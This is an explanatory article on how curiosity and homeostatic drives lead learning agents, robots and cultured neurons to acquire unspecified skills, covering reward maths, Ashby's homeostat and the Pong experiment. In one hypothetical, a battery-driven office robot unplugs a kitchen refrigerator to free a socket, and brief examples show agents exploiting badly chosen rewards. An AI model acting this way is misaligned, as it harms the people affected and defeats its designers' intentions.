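# How curiosity and homeostatic drives lead artificial agents to unintended learning

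## What are intrinsic and homeostatic drives, and what counts as unintended learning?

Most artificial agents that learn by trial and error learn from a score that a person has tied to a task, such as points in a video game or metres walked. A smaller group learns from drives, which are signals that an agent generates itself, whatever its task, and even without one. Homeostatic drives imitate bodily needs by pushing the agent to return an internal quantity, such as stored energy, to a target value called its set point. They are named after homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady. Other drives, of which curiosity is the best known, concern knowledge or skill for its own sake, and researchers group them under the term intrinsic motivation. Agents with either kind of drive often acquire abilities that their training signal does not measure,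 including some that their designers would rather they lacked.

Some authors use "drive" more narrowly. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) uses the word only for temporary needs, such as thirst, that serve a single fixed objective, such as survival or exploration. The broad sense is more useful for comparing agents because it includes both thirst and curiosity as signals that an agent can learn from.

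### Learning from reward

Nearly all such agents use reinforcement learning, a family of methods for improving behaviour by trial and error. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, sets out the parts. An agent interacts with its environment in a series of time steps. At each step it receives a description of the situation, the state, and selects an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

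G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and if γ is close to 1, it gives distant rewards almost full weight.

The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. Its reward is 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Suppose that the battery is low, a search brings in two cans on average, a full charge lasts for two searches, γ is 0.9, and only the next three steps count. If the robot recharges first and then searches twice, its rewards are 0, 2 and 2, for a return of 0 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42. If it searches at once and the battery holds, it then recharges and searches again, and the rewards are 2, 0 and 2, for a return of 3.62. If the battery dies on that first search, the rewards are −3, 2 and 2, for a return of 0.42.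 Searching at once therefore has the higher expected return only if the battery holds more than about 94% of the time. If the odds are worse, a robot that learns well will recharge first, even though recharging brings no reward.

This robot is a task-reward agent. Its designer chose a task, and the reward scores success at it. But Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the theory requires only some function that turns states into numbers, whatever its source. Barto explains that the reward can come from inside an animal or robot. Many readers had concluded otherwise because the usual diagram shows the reward arriving from the environment, but the "agent" in that diagram is only the component that learns from reward. The component that computes the reward is outside the learning component but can be inside the same body. *Finite Markov Decision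 Processes* draws the boundary in the same place for a practical reason: the reward defines the problem, so the learning component must not be able to alter it at will.

Here, "learner" means that component, and "agent" means the whole robot or program, including whatever computes its drives. An engineer can connect a battery gauge or a measure of surprise to the learner's reward input, and the learner will work exactly as it did when rewarded for collecting cans. Most drive-based agents therefore maximise a reward, just as the can collector does. These include curious robots and, in most designs, robots with an artificial hunger, whose reward is the amount by which an event moves their internal state towards the set point.

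### From tissue needs to curiosity

The idea of drives predates reinforcement learning. In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that all behaviour stems from bodily deficits such as hunger and thirst, and that reducing a deficit reinforces the behaviour that reduced it. Later in that decade the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own connections until its variables returned within bounds. Animal experiments soon challenged Hull's theory. Barto recounts that hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and that monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles with no food on offer. Around 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber implemented curiosity in a program by rewarding a learner according to the errors of its own predictive model. Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *Intrinsically motivated machines*,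 count this among the first computational systems with a form of artificial curiosity.

Some psychologists had tried to save Hull's theory by adding drives to explore and to manipulate. Robert White objected in 1959 that these differed from the other drives. Exploring doesn't correct a shortage in the body's tissues, and it has no natural end point like a full stomach. An increase in the drive can also be rewarding, as when an animal seeks novelty, whereas in Hull's theory only decreases are rewarding.

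Later neuroscience experiments give White some support. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes monkeys that had an even chance of a large or small juice reward and could first look at either a cue that revealed which was coming or one that revealed nothing. The choice had no effect on the reward, but the monkeys came to prefer the informative cue, and in a follow-up study they gave up a little juice to see it. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, encoded the value of the information separately from the value of the juice, while dopamine neurons in the midbrain responded to both. This fits the idea that separate signals feed a common learner. However, the information was about juice, so the experiments show that monkeys value advance knowledge of a reward, which is narrower than curiosity about the world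 in general.

### Internal is not the same as intrinsic

Two distinctions run together in much of this literature. The first concerns where the signal originates: inside the agent (internal) or outside it (external). The second concerns what the signal is about: knowledge and skill as such (intrinsic) or some further need or outcome (extrinsic). Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, separate them with a child doing homework:

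- A child who works to escape punishment by the parents has an external and extrinsic motive.
- A child who works because good marks may lead to a dream job has an internal motive, since nobody else supplies it, but an extrinsic one, since the homework serves a separate end.
- A child who enjoys the mathematics has a motive that is internal and intrinsic.

They give no example of a motive that is both external and intrinsic, and it is hard to construct one. Measuring surprise, for instance, requires access to the agent's expectations, which are inside the agent.

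The phrase "for its own sake" is too loose to program, and Oudeyer and Kaplan think it can become circular. They replace it with a criterion from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who traced exploration to novelty, surprise, complexity and similar properties, all of which depend on comparing pieces of information. By this criterion, a motive is intrinsic if it depends mainly on such comparisons, regardless of what the information means. For example, if a robot's program had no record of which sensor channel carried battery charge and which carried sound, it could still reward surprising readings, but it could not reward high battery charge without identifying the battery channel.

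The criterion yields three families of intrinsic motivation. Knowledge-based motives depend on how the agent's predictions compare with what it then senses. Competence-based motives depend on how far the agent reaches goals it set itself. The third family, which Oudeyer and Kaplan call morphological, depends on current relations among sensor channels and uses no stored knowledge or skill. The first two usually change as the agent learns, so a situation that once interested it no longer does, while morphological motives usually stay fixed.

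Hunger is not an intrinsic drive, even though the signal comes from inside the body. The signal is specifically about food, and it is useless to an animal that cannot tell energy from anything else. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the search for food or water, to keep the metabolism in balance, as their typical example of a motive that is not intrinsic.

The neuroscientist Gianluca Baldassarre reaches the same conclusion from biology. In *What are intrinsic motivations?*, Baldassarre (2011) traces extrinsic learning signals to the regulation of the body and intrinsic ones to events within the brain. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, adds differences in purpose and timing. Hunger leads an animal to food, which is useful at once, while curiosity leads it to knowledge and skills that become useful later, when it needs them to get food or escape danger. Hunger also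 comes back after a meal, whereas curiosity about a particular fact tends to disappear for good once the animal has learned it, unless the animal forgets.

Baldassarre's scheme classes both an animal's bodily needs and a robot user's goals as "extrinsic." This is awkward for research on machines, because an artificial hunger and a reward for collecting cans get the same label, although only the reward for cans is defined by a task. "Task reward" is a safer name for that kind of reward.

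Other authors use the labels differently. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) follows Oudeyer and Kaplan, and treats learning under the supervision of "an expert or need" as extrinsic. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2021) discusses robots that maintain internal needs under the heading of intrinsic motivation, and *Improving the Survival Time of Multiagents in Social Dilemmas* (2022) equates intrinsic with internal reward. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, argue that nature doesn't give animals points as a video game does, so an animal has to work out for itself what the taste of an apple is worth. They conclude that rewards must be "intrinsic, not extrinsic". Their argument is sound, but it shows only that rewards are internal. A claim about "intrinsically motivated agents" may therefore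 concern curiosity, hunger or both, and readers can tell which only from a description of the reward.

Barto doubts that there is a sharp line between intrinsic rewards and others. In computer experiments by Satinder Singh and colleagues, a search program tested many reward functions across a range of environments and kept those whose agents did best on a separate measure of evolutionary fitness. Rewards that favoured exploration as well as eating could beat rewards for eating alone. On Barto's view, all rewards ultimately serve reproduction, and the ones people call intrinsic do so less directly and less reliably. That is a good reason to expect a continuum in animals, whose rewards get their purpose from evolution. The argument is weaker for artificial agents, because an engineer can read the code and see whether the reward depends on a battery level or a prediction error. Some cases are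 still hard to classify, such as empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over what it will observe. Baldassarre counts it as intrinsic because it helps an agent acquire skills, although it does not measure what the agent knows.

What separates the three kinds of signal, then, is mostly their content:

| | Task reward | Homeostatic drive | Intrinsic motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
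| What it measures | Success at a task the designer chose | How far an internal variable is from its set point, or how much nearer it has moved | Knowledge, skill or control |
| Whether it can be satisfied | Depends on the task: a maze has an exit, a game score may have no upper limit | Yes, until the variable drifts again | Often for one item at a time, seldom overall |
| Whether it refers to a task | Yes | No | No |

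### Three senses of "unintended"

Suppose the office robot no longer earns reward for cans and has only a single homeostatic drive, which rewards it whenever its battery charge moves towards a set point of 80 per cent. After some weeks it has learned the layout of the building, how to push doors open with its arm, and that unplugging the kitchen refrigerator frees a socket close to its usual route. All of this learning is unintended, but in different senses.

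The robot learns the building's layout while looking for power, but it does not set out to do so, and no part of its reward measures that knowledge. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought animals learn this way all the time, building maps of their surroundings whether or not any reward or need is involved.

Learning counts as unintended only if the designer did not specify it. The engineer wrote a rule about battery charge and nothing about doors. If the robot plans ahead, opening a door may well be one of its subgoals, but the engineer still did not specify it. Suppose the engineer also added a world model, a component that learns to predict what the robot will observe after each action, and trained it on its prediction errors. The engineer would then have specified better prediction, even if the robot never acted in order to predict better.

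Behavior can be unintended in the sense that it was **not wanted by the designer**. The engineer did not specify what the robot did with the refrigerator either, and would have forbidden it if asked. Yet the robot may have planned it step by step, because an agent can fully intend an act that its designer did not want.

Side-effect learning occurs when an agent acquires knowledge or skill that its training signal does not specify. Unwanted learning is the part of this that the designer would reject. Neither term covers behaviour that a badly chosen signal does specify. If an engineer rewarded a robot for time spent on its charger, for example, the robot might never leave it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* similarly warns that a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when this loses the game.

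Designers often want side-effect learning. They build curious robots so that the robots will acquire skills nobody has listed in advance. Kaplan and Oudeyer put a four-legged robot on a play mat with some toys and a second robot that could answer its sounds, and rewarded the first robot for improving its predictions. In a typical run, it ended up vocalising towards the other robot and listening to the imitations that came back. Its designers had not programmed an interest in vocal exchange and were pleased to see one. But the same drive could have taught the robot to bark at a sleeping baby, if there had been one on the mat and it had cried in a way the robot could learn to predict.

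## Can a system learn just by restoring its own balance?

It can, within limits. Some systems change their own connections when an internal quantity goes out of bounds and stop when it returns, with no reward to maximise. Others follow local rules that have a similar effect. Such systems have recovered from reversed wiring, steered robots away from walls and improved at a simple video game. Whether this counts as learning depends on whether the change lasts and whether it helps in new conditions. The source of the goal also matters, because an experimenter who sets the bounds determines much of what the system will do.

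### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, asked how a machine could come to behave well in a situation nobody had prepared it for. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it or dab at it with a paw. Later it sits where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. Ashby proposed that a brain does this by changing its own connections whenever an essential variable, a quantity the animal must keep within limits to survive, goes outside those limits.

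The homeostat, which Ashby built to test the idea, has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the angles of the magnets play the part of essential variables. It works like this:

1. Each magnet's distance from its central position sets the size of an electric current, which flows to the other three units and back to its own. The currents push on the magnets, so every movement alters the currents that caused it.
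2. The strength and direction of the connections determine what follows. With some settings, the magnets return to the centre after a push. With others, each movement feeds the next and the magnets swing outwards.
3. If a magnet swings past about 45 degrees, a relay closes and a rotary switch steps to its next position. This gives the unit new connection settings, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers.
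4. If the magnet is still beyond the limit two or three seconds later, the switch steps again. Once the magnets settle, the relay stays open and the settings stay as they are.

Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 combinations. Ashby called systems of this kind ultrastable. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo (2006) describes them as having double feedback, with one loop between the system and its surroundings and another from the essential variables to the connections that govern behaviour. The homeostat has a limit but no reward, and it does not rank its settings or record how well each one did.

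Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it makes every roll worse until the plane is lost. A homeostat in its place would make the roll worse only until the roll crossed the limit, and would then rewire itself until it found a setting that levelled the plane. When Ashby reversed a connection by hand on the real machine, the unit went through three settings that failed before it kept the fourth. Ashby also tied two of the magnets together with a glass fibre, which nobody had planned for when the machine was built. The homeostat found settings that worked with the fibre in place, and became unstable again when Ashby removed it.

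The homeostat copes well with new conditions but retains very little. Ashby conceded that if it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it starts again from nothing, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. The machine could do better when Ashby switched repeatedly between two conditions, because only a setting that suited both could last, but it still showed no gradual improvement.

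Ashby set the machine's goal by choosing the limits, and he could also train it to obey an arbitrary rule. He pushed the first magnet, and if the second moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing the third to an extreme position. After two punishments, the second magnet moved the opposite way from the first, and it kept doing so in later tests.

Different behaviours can also satisfy the same limits. In *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, Battle put a two-unit homeostat on a wheeled robot and randomised its connections whenever the light reaching it fell too low or a motor stuck at full power. Battle counted a setting as stable if it lasted a minute. Many of the stable robots spun on the spot, which is an easy way to keep the light constant. One drove backwards in circles around the lamp, taking just under seven seconds per lap. Both behaviours satisfied the limits,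 though nobody had specified either.

### Why random rewiring does not scale

Suppose that a machine has n variables, and that after each random rewiring each variable has an independent one-in-two chance of settling. The machine stops only when they all settle at once. The chance of that on any one try is (1/2)ⁿ, so success takes 2ⁿ tries on average. If each try lasts three seconds, the waiting time grows like this:

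| Variables | Average number of tries | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 48 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 51 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 36 days |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | about 105,000 years |

This happens because the machine does not keep partial successes. If each of the 20 variables could keep its setting once it had settled, while the others went on searching, they would all settle after about six tries.

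Ashby made a similar calculation for environments. If one random setting in ten suits any given environment, and the machine needs a second on average to find one, then finding a setting that suits twenty environments at once would take 3.2 billion centuries. Interaction between the variables makes a suitable setting even harder to find. One in four random linear systems with two variables is stable, and Ashby's tests with larger systems suggested that the chance of stability soon becomes small as variables are added.

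Ashby's remedy was to let the parts affect one another only some of the time, so that one part can adapt without upsetting the rest. For example, a learner driver who swerves at every gear change has to learn to keep steering separate from changing gear. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, also blamed random search for the homeostat's failure to scale, and replaced it with reinforcement learning.

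### A robot that adapts to inverted vision

A real neuron that fires too much or too little adjusts its connections until its firing returns to its usual range, a process called homeostatic plasticity. In 2000 Di Paolo gave a simulated robot a rule based on this process. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* describes the study as a minimal replication of an experiment by Taylor (1962), in which a person adapted to spectacles that distorted vision.

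A small neural network connected the robot's two light sensors to its two wheels. A neuron's incoming connections changed only while its firing was out of bounds. Di Paolo produced the networks with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies the best candidates and keeps the improvements. It selected for both approaching a series of lights and keeping the neurons' firing within bounds.

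Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. The robot turned away from lights it would previously have approached, its neurons went out of bounds, and its connections began to change. After a long adjustment, it approached lights again, although the evolutionary runs had never included swapped sensors.

This is stronger evidence of learning than the homeostat offers, because the robot recovered a whole pattern of behaviour. But nothing in the robot measured its success at reaching lights during its lifetime, and its neurons could in principle have returned to within their bounds while it sat in the dark. The robot approached lights again because evolution had favoured networks in which approaching lights and staying in balance went together. The goal came from Di Paolo's selection score, and plasticity restored a link that evolution had already made.

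A further problem is whether such a robot can keep its old behaviour as well as the new one. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* examines whether a loss of balance could make an adapted robot switch between behaviours it already has.

### Homeokinesis: balance without rest

A system that seeks only balance may do nothing at all, or spin on the spot like Battle's robot. The roboticists Ralf Der and Georg Martius developed homeokinesis to avoid this. Their robots have a simple world model and a controller that changes continuously as the robot moves. For a robot with one sensor, the changes reduce this quantity:

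E = (ξ / L)²

Here ξ is the world model's prediction error, and L is the sensitivity of the loop through controller, body and sensor, meaning how much a small change in the current sensor reading alters the next one. With an error of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, E is 0.04. If the sensitivity rises to 2 and the error stays the same, E falls to 0.0025.

A motionless robot may predict its readings almost perfectly, but its loop damps small disturbances, so dividing by L magnifies the remaining error. Reducing E therefore makes the loop more sensitive, until tiny disturbances grow into movement. The sensitivity cannot rise forever, because violent movement is hard to predict and pushes the motors to their limits, so the robot ends up active but fairly predictable.

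The resulting movements depend on the robot's body. A ball-shaped robot with movable weights inside begins to roll, first around one axis and later around another, and robots with many joints fall into coordinated rhythms. Der and Martius did not specify rolling, so this is a fairly pure case of side-effect learning. The controller never stops changing, and each behaviour disappears as the next one develops unless an engineer adds a separate memory to store it.

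Homeokinesis has more of an objective than the homeostat because it reduces a number. But that number describes the robot's own dynamics, and the controller follows the number's slope downward directly instead of trying actions and adding up rewards.

### Learning by stimulation avoidance

The homeostat has no information about which connection caused the imbalance. In networks of neurons, the timing of firing can provide some of that information. Under a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which biologists have found in animals from insects to humans, the connection from neuron A to neuron B gets stronger if A fires within 20 milliseconds before B, and weaker if A fires within 20 milliseconds after.

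Suppose an electrical stimulus keeps making A fire, and the experimenter switches it off whenever B fires. A fires just before B and then goes quiet, so the connection strengthens and B fires sooner next time. If B's firing switches the stimulus on instead, A fires just after B, so the connection weakens and B fires less. The network comes to avoid stimulation, although nothing in it measures how much stimulation it receives.

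In *Learning by Stimulation Avoidance*, Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2016) proposed this to explain experiments that Shahaf and Marom published in 2001 and 2002. In those experiments, rat neurons in a dish learned to produce a chosen firing pattern when doing so ended an electrical stimulus. Sinapayen and colleagues simulated networks of 100 neurons and stopped the stimulus only when at least four of the ten neurons in one output zone fired while fewer than four fired in another. Eighteen of the 20 networks learned to do this quickly and reliably, after about three minutes on average, and none did without stimulation.

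Both zones became more active, and at equal rates, so the networks had learned to fire them at different moments but had not learned to favour one. To produce a preference, the researchers had to add a burst of stimulation whenever the second zone fired.

They then connected networks to a simulated robot that moved constantly around a walled arena. Its distance sensors stimulated the network more strongly as a wall came closer, so steering away reduced the stimulation. By the end of the experiment, these robots spent 43% of their time close to walls. Robots whose networks received constant stimulation spent 64% of their time there, because the extra activity made them turn at random. Robots that received the same average amount of stimulation as the learning robots, but unrelated to the walls, spent more than 80% of their time close to walls. This is good evidence that the robots learned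 from the timing of the stimulation and did not merely turn at random because of it.

These networks store what they learn in their connections, but it fades because each connection loses a small fraction of its strength every millisecond. Without further strengthening, a connection would fall to half its strength in about 23 minutes. The researchers also set the goal when they wired the sensors to the stimulus. If stimulation grew stronger away from the walls, the same rule should produce a robot that stays close to them. Because the robot moved at a constant speed, it could not use the simplest solution, stopping where there was little stimulation. Sinapayen and colleagues acknowledge that such networks can fall into the "dark room paradox", in which a system avoids input by cutting off all its sources.

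### Neurons that played Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the most famous experiment of this kind. The researchers grew human and mouse cortical neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position by where and how often they stimulated the culture. Activity in some regions of the chip moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.

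When the paddle hit the ball, the whole culture received a regular pulse for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The design came from the theory that living systems act to minimise surprise. If the theory holds for neurons in a dish, they should change their activity in ways that make the unpredictable input less frequent.

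In 20-minute sessions, both human and mouse cultures had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. In that later period they outperformed every control group: chips with no cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a computer program that moved the paddle at random. The random program moved the paddle more than the neurons did, so extra movement alone does not explain the improvement.

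A second experiment varied the feedback. Cultures that received full feedback improved over the session, while those that received signals about the ball but no feedback did not. For the no-feedback group, the ball kept bouncing after a miss. In a third group, silence replaced the feedback stimulation. These cultures did not improve significantly, but later in the session they did slightly better than those with no feedback.

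That small advantage is hard to explain by stimulation avoidance alone. If ending a stimulus strengthens the activity that came before it, the cultures should have learned to miss when misses were followed by silence. The results do not fully fit the surprise theory either, because the neurons' own activity became more disordered after silence than after random stimulation, yet the cultures learned less from silence. Kagan and colleagues respond that silence was still followed by an unpredictable restart, and they call their evidence supportive but not conclusive. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the regular pulse after a hit stabilised the connections that had just been active.

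Much of the public dispute was about words. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), 30 researchers, including Balci and Ben Hamed, described a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had used "sentience" in a deliberately modest technical sense, and denied overselling the work. They accepted that their introduction had left out earlier studies the critics identified. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre found the result unsurprising and called it a matter of "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

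The critics have the stronger argument about vocabulary. The paper defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a far weaker meaning than most readers will give the word. Its claim to be first also needs qualifying, since Shahaf and Marom's neurons had learned to end a stimulus two decades earlier. But neither point weakens the evidence that the cultures' play improved.

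*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* later extended the experiment, using the same apparatus and the same two sources of neurons to compare cultures with deep reinforcement learning programs. The comparison helps show how quickly the cultures adapt, but it is weaker support than a replication by a separate laboratory with its own equipment. According to a review by Kagan and colleagues, limited work has demonstrated learning in closed-loop cultures, where the cells' activity affects their next input.

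It is reasonable to say that the cultures learned within a session, but doubtful that they learned between sessions, because they showed no robust improvement from day to day and seemed to start again each time. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this is because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory. Hits affected the neurons differently from misses only because the software followed hits with a regular pulse and misses with noise. The surprise theory predicts that if the software had swapped these signals, the same cultures would have learned to dodge the ball.

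## How does a bodily need become a reward?

Most drive-based agents, unlike homeostats and cultured neurons, learn from a reward, and a designer has to decide how to compute it. A fixed value for each outcome, such as 1 for every can the office robot collects, does not work for food, because a meal is worth a great deal to a starving animal and nothing to a full one. Homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning instead computes the reward as the body's distance from its set points before an event minus its distance afterwards.

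The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out the theory in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and expanded it in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). They started from Hull's idea that reducing a bodily deficit is rewarding. Others had already programmed it. In 1994 Hugues Bersini punished a simulated agent whenever an internal variable left a permitted range, and in 2006 George Konidaris and Andrew Barto used changes in drive as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin added a general formula for the drive and a proof about how an agent that learns from it behaves.

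### The drive function

The theory describes the body's internal state as a list of numbers, H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as blood sugar and temperature. A matching list, H*, holds the set points. The drive is a measure of the distance between the two:

d(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

An event such as a meal changes the internal state by some amount K, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

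r = d(H) − d(H + K)

If the drive rises, the reward is negative. The exponents n and m set the shape of the drive. When both are 2, the drive is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

Suppose that an animal needs food and water, that each has a set point of 10, and that the drive is the straight-line distance from those set points. At (4, 8) the animal is 6 units short of food and 2 short of water, so its drive is √(36 + 4), or about 6.3. Eating three units of food brings it to (7, 8), where its drive is √(9 + 4), or about 3.6. The reward is the drop in drive, about 2.7. Three more units give a reward of 1.6, and another three, which take the animal past its set point for food, give −1.6. For an animal that starts at (10, 10), eating three units gives a reward of −3, so satiation follows from the definition of reward without a separate rule.

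At (4, 0) the animal is as hungry as it was at (4, 8), but its severe thirst makes food less rewarding. Three units of food now reduce its drive only from 11.66 to 10.44, a reward of about 1.2, while three units of water would give twice as much.

With straight-line distance, however, an animal that has all the water it needs gets the same reward from each unit of food no matter how hungry it is, because its drive equals its shortfall of food. Changing the exponents can correct this. For a single need, the drive is the shortfall raised to the power n/m, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal only if n is greater than m. If m is 1, the drive is a sum of separate terms, one for each need, so thirst has no effect on the reward for food. In the 2014 paper, Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1. The table gives the reward for three units of food under different exponents. Reward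 sizes can be compared only within a row.

| Exponents | Hungry, at (4, 10) | Less hungry, at (7, 10) | Hungry and very thirsty, at (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, m = 2 (straight-line distance) | 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| n = 2, m = 1 (squared distance) | 27 | 9 | 27 |
| n = 4, m = 2 | 27 | 9 | 5.9 |

Only the last row has both effects. Later experiments often use simpler drives. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal using the squared distance multiplied by 100, and subtracted small penalties for poor posture and effort. In that design, a shortage of one nutrient does not reduce the reward for the other. Any competition between the two needs arises because the animal cannot be in two places at once.

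The use of the letters m and n also varies between papers. The 2011 paper prints the condition as m > n > 2. Under that condition, an animal with a single need would get less reward from the same food the hungrier it was. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) uses the 2014 condition but swaps the two letters.

Animals behave roughly as the formula implies. When experimenters make a rat press a lever more times for each successive reward, it keeps pressing longer if it is hungrier or the portions are bigger. Animals short of calcium lose some of their appetite for phosphorus. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the form of the drive to fit such findings, so the fit is weak evidence that the form is right. Portion size offers a better test. Some earlier models multiplied the size of a portion by the animal's hunger, so a bigger portion was always worth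 more. Under drive reduction, a portion is worth most when it exactly fills the deficit, and a portion more than twice that size is worse than no food.

### Taste as a forecast

Digestion takes hours, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once, before the body has digested it. Rats learn quickly to run down an alley for milk they can drink, but not for milk delivered straight to the stomach, although both reduce the same deficit. Critics used this finding against Hull's theory that reducing a need reinforces behavior.

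Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what food will do for the body, and computes the reward from that estimate. They tested the idea by simulating an experiment that McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty birds had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water, to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. Only the birds that could taste the water switched to the yellow key. The simulated birds did the same, because their estimate for water they could not taste stayed at zero. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends this approach to salt.

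A forecast of nourishment based on taste can be wrong, as with saccharine, which tastes nourishing but isn't. When Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus for very palatable food to the reward, their simulated animal settled above its set point and kept overeating.

### Why maximising this reward keeps the body stable

The theory's main result is that an agent that gets as much of this reward as possible also stays as close as possible to its set points. Suppose that the drive starts at d₀, moves through d₁, d₂ and so on, and ends at 0. The return is

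(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + …

Every drive after d₀ appears twice. For example, d₁ appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and a factor of γ, which together make −(1 − γ)d₁. In the same way, d₂ contributes −γ(1 − γ)d₂. Collecting the terms gives

Return = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The sum in the last bracket is the discounted deviation, which is the agent's total distance from its set points over time, with later distances counting for less. The agent cannot change d₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever γ is below 1. The path with the smallest discounted deviation must therefore have the highest return, and the other way round. Two paths of three steps each illustrate this:

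| Drive at each step | Discounted deviation (γ = 0.9) | Return (γ = 0.9) | Return (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 6, 8, 4, 0 | 11.6 | 4.84 | 6 |

Without discounting (γ = 1), the intermediate drives cancel and the rewards sum to the initial drive, d₀, so every path that reaches the set point earns the same total. Similarly, if a walker were paid a pound for each metre of descent and charged a pound for each metre of climb, the total would depend only on the starting and finishing heights. The walker would have no reason to hurry down unless early payments were worth more than late ones.

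The same result also follows from reward shaping, which adds hints to a reward so that an agent learns faster. In 1999 Ng and colleagues proved that hints of the form γΦ(after) − Φ(before), where Φ is a function of the state, leave the best policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is because the hints add the same constant to every policy's return from a given starting state. If Φ = −d, where d is the drive, the hint is d(before) − γd(after). Subtracting a penalty of (1 − γ)d(after) gives the drive-reduction reward. An agent with this reward therefore receives a small penalty at every step it is away from its set points, and the hint gives it immediate credit for progress.

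Keramati and Gutkin's proof covers only paths that end at the set point. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gives a formula for episodes that end anywhere. It has an extra term for the final drive. With γ at 0.99, the final drive counts a hundred times more than it would as an intermediate step. In a short episode, an agent can therefore earn more reward than another while deviating more from the set point. For example, in a two-step episode with a starting drive of 6 and γ of 0.9, an agent whose drive goes from 6 to 5 to 0 earns 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. An agent whose drive goes from 6 to 1 and stays there earns only 5, although its discounted deviation is 1.9 and the first agent's is 5. In a long episode, discounting shrinks the extra term to almost nothing, so maximizing reward is still equivalent to minimizing discounted deviation for an agent that keeps going with its drive within bounds.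 Under Metoyer's formula, an episode's total discounted reward also cannot exceed its starting drive.

### Does stability require discounting?

Keramati and Gutkin concluded from the case where γ is 1 that animals have to discount the future to stay stable. A reviewer for *eLife*, which published the reviews alongside the 2014 paper, found this bizarre. The argument treats warming from 37°C to 45°C and cooling back to 37°C as a path an animal might take if it did not discount, but an animal that reaches 45°C dies. The reviewer thought it more plausible that animals discount because the distant future is uncertain.

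Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation and added a simulation of how an animal might avoid lethal states it has never experienced. The simulated agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at a time. Each step away from the set point brought a punishment, which made the agent less likely to repeat that step, and in a million trials the agent never went more than 40 units from the set point. This works because the agent moves in small steps and lethal states are far away, so it would not protect an animal that could poison itself with one bite.

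The reviewer was right about discounting. The theory needs discounting because its reward is based on changes in drive. If the agent instead lost points equal to its drive at every step, it would lose 3 points on the direct path in the table above and 12 on the roundabout one, so it would prefer the direct path even without discounting (γ = 1). The need for discounting therefore depends on how the reward is defined, and is weak evidence about why animals discount.

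### Shivering before the cold

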